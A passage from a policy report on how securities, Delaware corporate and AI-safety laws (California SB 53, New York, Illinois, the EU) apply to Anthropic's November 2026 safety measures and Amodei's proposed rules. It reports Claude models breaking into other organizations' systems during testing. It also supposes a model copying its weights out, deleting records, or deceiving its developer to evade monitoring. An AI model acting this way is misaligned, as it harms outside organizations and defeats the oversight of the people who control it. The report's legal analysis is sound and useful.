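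The essay may not explain the rest either. AI shares were moving together that month, and Stan reports that US indexes hit seven-month lows on the day of Anthropic's debut because of worries about the outlook for AI. An economist would start by subtracting the market's movement on November 30. The remainder would still combine the effects of the training delay, the release pause, the proposed law and anything else investors learned that day. If the prospectus had already disclosed the delay, the share price should already have reflected it.

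### When a model breaks in

Since late 2023, listed companies have had to report a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The US attorney general can postpone a report that would endanger national security or public safety.

The SEC defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through the company's information systems that jeopardizes those systems or the information in them. The definition does not require a human attacker or malice, and the SEC wrote when it adopted the rule that an accident can count. If Claude copied its weights to an outside server, or deleted records that Anthropic needed, this would very likely be an incident, and the remaining question would be whether it was material.

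The summer's break-ins are a harder case because Anthropic's models did their damage in other organizations' systems, and the definition covers only the reporting company's own systems and information. Even if Anthropic had been listed then, it might not have had to file a report, though a listed victim might have. Anthropic could still have had to tell investors another way, for example if it faced large claims for damages. The definition suits Anthropic poorly, since its most serious incidents may well happen on other people's computers.

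The October intrusion by the security startup Cathedral fits the definition much better, because it reached Anthropic's own business systems. But it happened before the listing, when the Form 8-K rule didn't yet apply to Anthropic.

Annual reports must also describe how a company manages cybersecurity risk and how its board oversees that work. Anthropic's first such description is due in March 2027. It would be a natural place to explain what the delay did to protect model weights, though the rule doesn't require that much detail.

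### Directors' duties in Delaware

Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance several interests, not only shareholders', but doesn't say how much weight to give each. A director who makes an informed decision without a conflict of interest meets this duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision. Under that standard, a board could defend waiting 14 days, 90 days or not at all.

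Only shareholders can sue to enforce this requirement. Members of the public can't, however badly a model harms them, because the company's public benefit purpose gives directors no duty to them. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic had roughly 17 billion shares, so a 2% stake would have cost about $28 billion at the offering price. About 24,000 shares are now enough. **Going public made it far easier for shareholders to bring a suit in defense of Anthropic's mission**, although winning one is no easier than before.

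An investor who thinks Anthropic is spending too much on safety faces the same threshold and would probably also lose. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its directors' duties may conflict with financial performance and affect the value of the shares.

Delaware also requires the company to send shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and facts about that progress. It doesn't have to be public, and no outsider has to check it. Anthropic plans to go further by publishing a benefit report every year.

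Another duty, which may have more force in a crisis, comes from a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about the company's central risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, yet the board had no committee or regular process for discussing it. A similar suit over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes was settled for $237.5 million.

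Model safety is surely as central to Anthropic as food safety was to Blue Bell. But Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and the company produces regular Risk Reports, so a claim that its directors made no effort to oversee it would probably fail. A claim that they ignored a warning, such as the July break-ins, is easier to imagine. If something similar happened again, a court could ask what the directors did after hearing about the break-ins. Shareholders would look for the answer in board minutes, especially since Delaware narrowed their right to inspect other records in 2025.

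These suits rarely succeed, and courts are more willing to hear them when a company has broken a law than when it has misjudged a business risk. A Delaware judge dismissed a suit against SolarWinds's directors over the attack on the company partly for this reason. A suit over outsiders stealing Claude's weights would closely resemble the SolarWinds case. If Claude harmed the public after the board had heard repeated warnings, the suit would be more like the Boeing case, especially if Anthropic had also broken a safety statute.

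### Nasdaq's rules on the board

Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors and independent oversight of executive pay and board nominations. A "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, is exempt. Anthropic has described itself as a controlled company since its first public filing, because of the founders' special share. It uses the exemption at least for nominations, since Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that handles them. It may not need the exemption for the board as a whole, because four of its six directors in October were not executives, and they would make a majority if all four meet Nasdaq's tests of independence.

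No exemption applies to the audit committee. It must have at least three members, all independent and able to read financial statements, although a newly listed company has up to a year to make every member independent. The committee hires and oversees the auditor, and must give employees a confidential way to complain about accounting. Nasdaq doesn't require a similar channel for complaints about model safety, and it doesn't require a safety committee. Anthropic chose to have one, and Nasdaq's rules would let the company dissolve it at any time.

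For the November measures, these rules come to the following, leaving aside laws written specifically for AI:

| November measure | What securities and company law require | When that could matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day waiting period | Neither the measure nor, for now, disclosure | If the wait comes to affect results, or Anthropic drops it but still describes it as in force |
| Postponed pre-training | Disclosure, if material | In the prospectus if Anthropic decided on it by November 18, and in later reports if it affects results |
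| Limited internal deployment | Neither, in most cases | If an incident behind a limit is itself material |
| Pause in general releases | Disclosure, if material | In the annual report, if the pause noticeably affects revenue |
| Security fixes and staff moves | Disclosure about cybersecurity, but not these particular fixes or moves | In the yearly description of cyber risk, and within four business days of judging an incident material |

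## Which AI safety laws bind Anthropic, and what would its own proposals add?

California law requires Anthropic to follow the safety framework it publishes, so a voluntary measure becomes a legal duty once the company writes it into that framework, though the company can later remove it. This law and similar ones apply to Anthropic because it trains very large models and has high revenue, whether or not its shares are listed. In his November essay, Amodei proposed much stronger rules, including giving the government power to stop a training run.

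### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law, available in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about nine times that revenue threshold.

Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident also has to involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

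The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for security and no limit on acceptable risk, so a company can comply with a weak framework as long as it follows it.

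**Internal use.** A company that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its risk assessments. If it keeps the model internal, it doesn't have to publish one, but it sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. State officials may therefore know more than customers do about Anthropic's newest models while its pause in releases lasts.

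**Incidents.** The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death, injury or a full catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring also counts, if this shows materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Claude's break-ins during testing probably didn't qualify, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the models attacked outsiders rather than deceiving Anthropic.

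**Whistleblowers.** If employees handle the risk of such incidents, the company can't retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to the right people inside the company. This part of the law wouldn't protect an employee who took a concern to METR, which isn't on the list of recipients. The company must also let these employees report anonymously, and it must give its directors the reports every quarter.

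Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a breach that lasted for weeks could lead to more than one maximum penalty. Even so, the publicity would probably hurt Anthropic more than the fine.

### When a voluntary measure becomes binding

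SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework, and makes failing to comply a violation. Anthropic could add a sentence to its framework saying that no new frontier model will work on capabilities research for 14 days after training. If researchers then started using a model for that work on day nine, the attorney general could seek a penalty. Without that sentence, starting early would only break a promise made in an essay.

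How enforceable the duty is depends on the company's wording. The attorney general would have very little to enforce if the company wrote "we aim to wait 14 days where practicable" instead of "we will wait 14 days." The company can also change the text, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore cut the wait to seven days on March 1 and publish its justification on March 31.

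The document in which the sentence appears also matters. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and said its RSP would remain a voluntary policy. If the two are still separate, adding the wait to the RSP would not by itself make it enforceable in California. Amodei's hope to "formalize" the November measures suggests they were not yet in the compliance document when he wrote.

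A law that enforces only what companies choose to promise gives them a reason to promise less. Keeping the more ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy makes sense for a company whether it wants to experiment or to be able to back out.

The essay already has some legal force in California. SB 53 bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Anthropic therefore can't falsely say that it is waiting 14 days, even though it doesn't have to wait. Securities law has a similar effect, but under SB 53 the attorney general wouldn't need to show that the statement mattered to investors.

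### New York, Illinois, Europe and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That deadline is tight, given that Anthropic took a week in July to search its test records and publish what it found.

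Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Until then, Anthropic can choose which outsiders examine its safety work, except when regulators ask to see it.

Anthropic also sells Claude in the European Union, where providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, much more than California's penalty. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the duty depends on a definition of uncertain legal scope, and that OpenAI did not report an incident in May.

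At the federal level, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders can't tell what Anthropic has agreed to. Amodei had wanted a stricter order. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory testing, including for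 automated research.

### Amodei's five principles

The five principles for AI rules in Amodei's essay would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

| Principle | Proposed rule | What existing law covers | What Anthropic already does voluntarily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents | SB 53 covers release and internal use but not the start of training, and incident reports go to the state confidentially | Publishes Risk Reports and accounts of some incidents |
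| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or testers they license examine every frontier model, and the government can block releases, training and internal use | Audits in Illinois from 2028, and voluntary federal access before release | Invites outside testing, and has delayed a training run and paused releases |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly an employee's access | SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it uses third parties | Hosts a six-person team from METR |
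| Speed limit on RSI | A much more capable model can't help improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | No waiting period in SB 53 | Has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment |
| Pacing the frontier | An agency blocks models that reach capability thresholds without matching safety and security | SB 53 has thresholds, but each company defines its own | Will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied, without published criteria |

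A government power to block training would be the biggest change. Parekh says the second and fifth principles together come close to a license to train, because the government could stop a training run even when no danger was imminent. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic's experience in June may have influenced that request.

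Lifland supports the power but still expects contested judgments, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. He disagrees more with the fifth principle. In September, Amodei considered two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development: limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research, and blocking models that reach thresholds without adequate safety. Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer, whereas a limit on computing power slows companies regardless of how careful they are.

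Lifland prefers the limit on computing power. An inspector can count chips and hours of use, although it is harder to decide which work counts as capabilities research. Thresholds require someone to judge whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities, and there is no settled method for that. Thresholds would be the better rule if an agency had such a method, but today it would have to rely heavily on evidence from the company it regulates.

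Amodei also wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz quotes him, so that states could go further in most areas. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal ceiling without an equivalent duty would remove the mechanism that could make the voluntary 14-day wait enforceable. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they have complied with AI legislation.

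### Anthropic's weaker draft in October

Anthropic had recently been circulating a much weaker bill. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, ten days before the company made its prospectus public. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would have let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, defined by roughly the same casualty and dollar thresholds as in California's law. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could have suspended one.

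The draft would also have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would have let evaluators take payment from the companies they assessed, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. He said the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, warned that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

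In June, Anthropic had proposed stricter terms in its Advanced AI Framework. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would have required evaluators with no financial ties to the company and a system for assigning them. Congress could have overridden state law only with federal rules at least as strict.

Anthropic told lawmakers that its draft bill's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, as saying that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Cimino added that some ideas, such as pacing, were too new to have been turned into legal text. That explains the missing speed limit, but not why the draft's evaluators were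 less independent than those in the June framework.

The November principles, which came six weeks after the backlash, address most of these criticisms but are still an outline. The draft bill is better evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to accept in a negotiation, at least in October. A revised bill would show how many of the essay's proposals the company will ask for.

### Would a law remove the cost of slowing alone?

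Amodei's central argument for legislation is that voluntary safety measures fail if one company refuses to take part. A law that made Anthropic's rivals wait equally long would also remove the commercial disadvantage of waiting alone.

Anthropic's interest in keeping its place also makes some critics suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted in September that an unregulated race was a recipe for terrible outcomes, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race while it prepared to go public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei answered in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and his principles would give the decisions to public agencies. That is a good reply to Karpf's question about who should decide, but Anthropic would still have an interest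 in the details, such as where an agency sets the thresholds and whether the leader's current models fall below them.

A related objection is that regulation favors established companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and security over more revenue. Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. The best way to answer this objection is to exempt smaller companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. According to an article in Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to exempt companies behind the frontier.

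The exemption protects a small startup better than a serious challenger. A company with $600 million in revenue would owe California the same kinds of reports as Anthropic, which took in about 28 times as much in a single quarter. Those reports are unlikely to stop a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Thresholds that require matching safety measures could be a bigger barrier, because Anthropic can move more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work and a challenger may not have that many. But a newcomer with dangerous models and a small safety team is one of the cases the rule is meant to cover.

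### Can domestic rules work without China?

The first of two objections about China is that American rules would let Chinese companies catch up. Amodei answers that the United States can slow both sides by pacing its own companies while blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and Chinese remote access to data centers. He also wants better protection of model weights and algorithms, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. If these controls work, American companies can accept some delay without losing their lead. His argument is weaker if smuggling or theft continues.

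Lifland objects that a delay of this size is too short. He thinks that many years of slower progress are needed, far longer than the American lead, and that the United States therefore probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the lead allowed.

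Export controls don't resolve this objection, because they can delay a dangerous Chinese model but not make it safe. Amodei's September plan did include coordination with China, and in November he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents. He could best reply that domestic rules don't have to wait for a treaty, and that a country that already has inspectors and legal limits can offer more in a negotiation than one that has neither. That is a reason to pass the rules, but it doesn't resolve Lifland's doubt that they would be enough.

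### What OpenAI proposes

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argues that the rules should be shared because otherwise cautious companies fall behind.

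This is close to Amodei's fifth principle, but OpenAI is more specific about measurement. It suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and the results are hard to dispute if every company uses the same text and method. But much of a model's skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning after pre-training, so two models could predict text equally well and differ greatly in their ability to break into a network.

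OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei names an enforcer, which makes his proposal stronger, at least as written. The two proposals could be combined, with an agency using perplexity as one of several measures, and Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI for the idea. A purely voluntary agreement wouldn't solve the problem both companies describe, because a competitor could ignore the agreement.

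OpenAI also proposed legislation in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the plan for giving much more detail on overriding state laws than on the thresholds, measurements and assessors its system would depend on. Critics made a similar complaint about Anthropic's October draft.

### The prospects in Congress

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Senate Democrats have promised comprehensive AI legislation. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic and have not won over many people in politics.

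A bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects a veto and thinks a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate after seeing the consequences of doing nothing.

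States can act before this is settled. Amodei says his principles are meant for state and foreign laws too, and California could add a waiting period to SB 53 on its own. The waiting period would then apply to every large frontier developer within the state's jurisdiction, including OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic could no longer remove it by editing its own framework.
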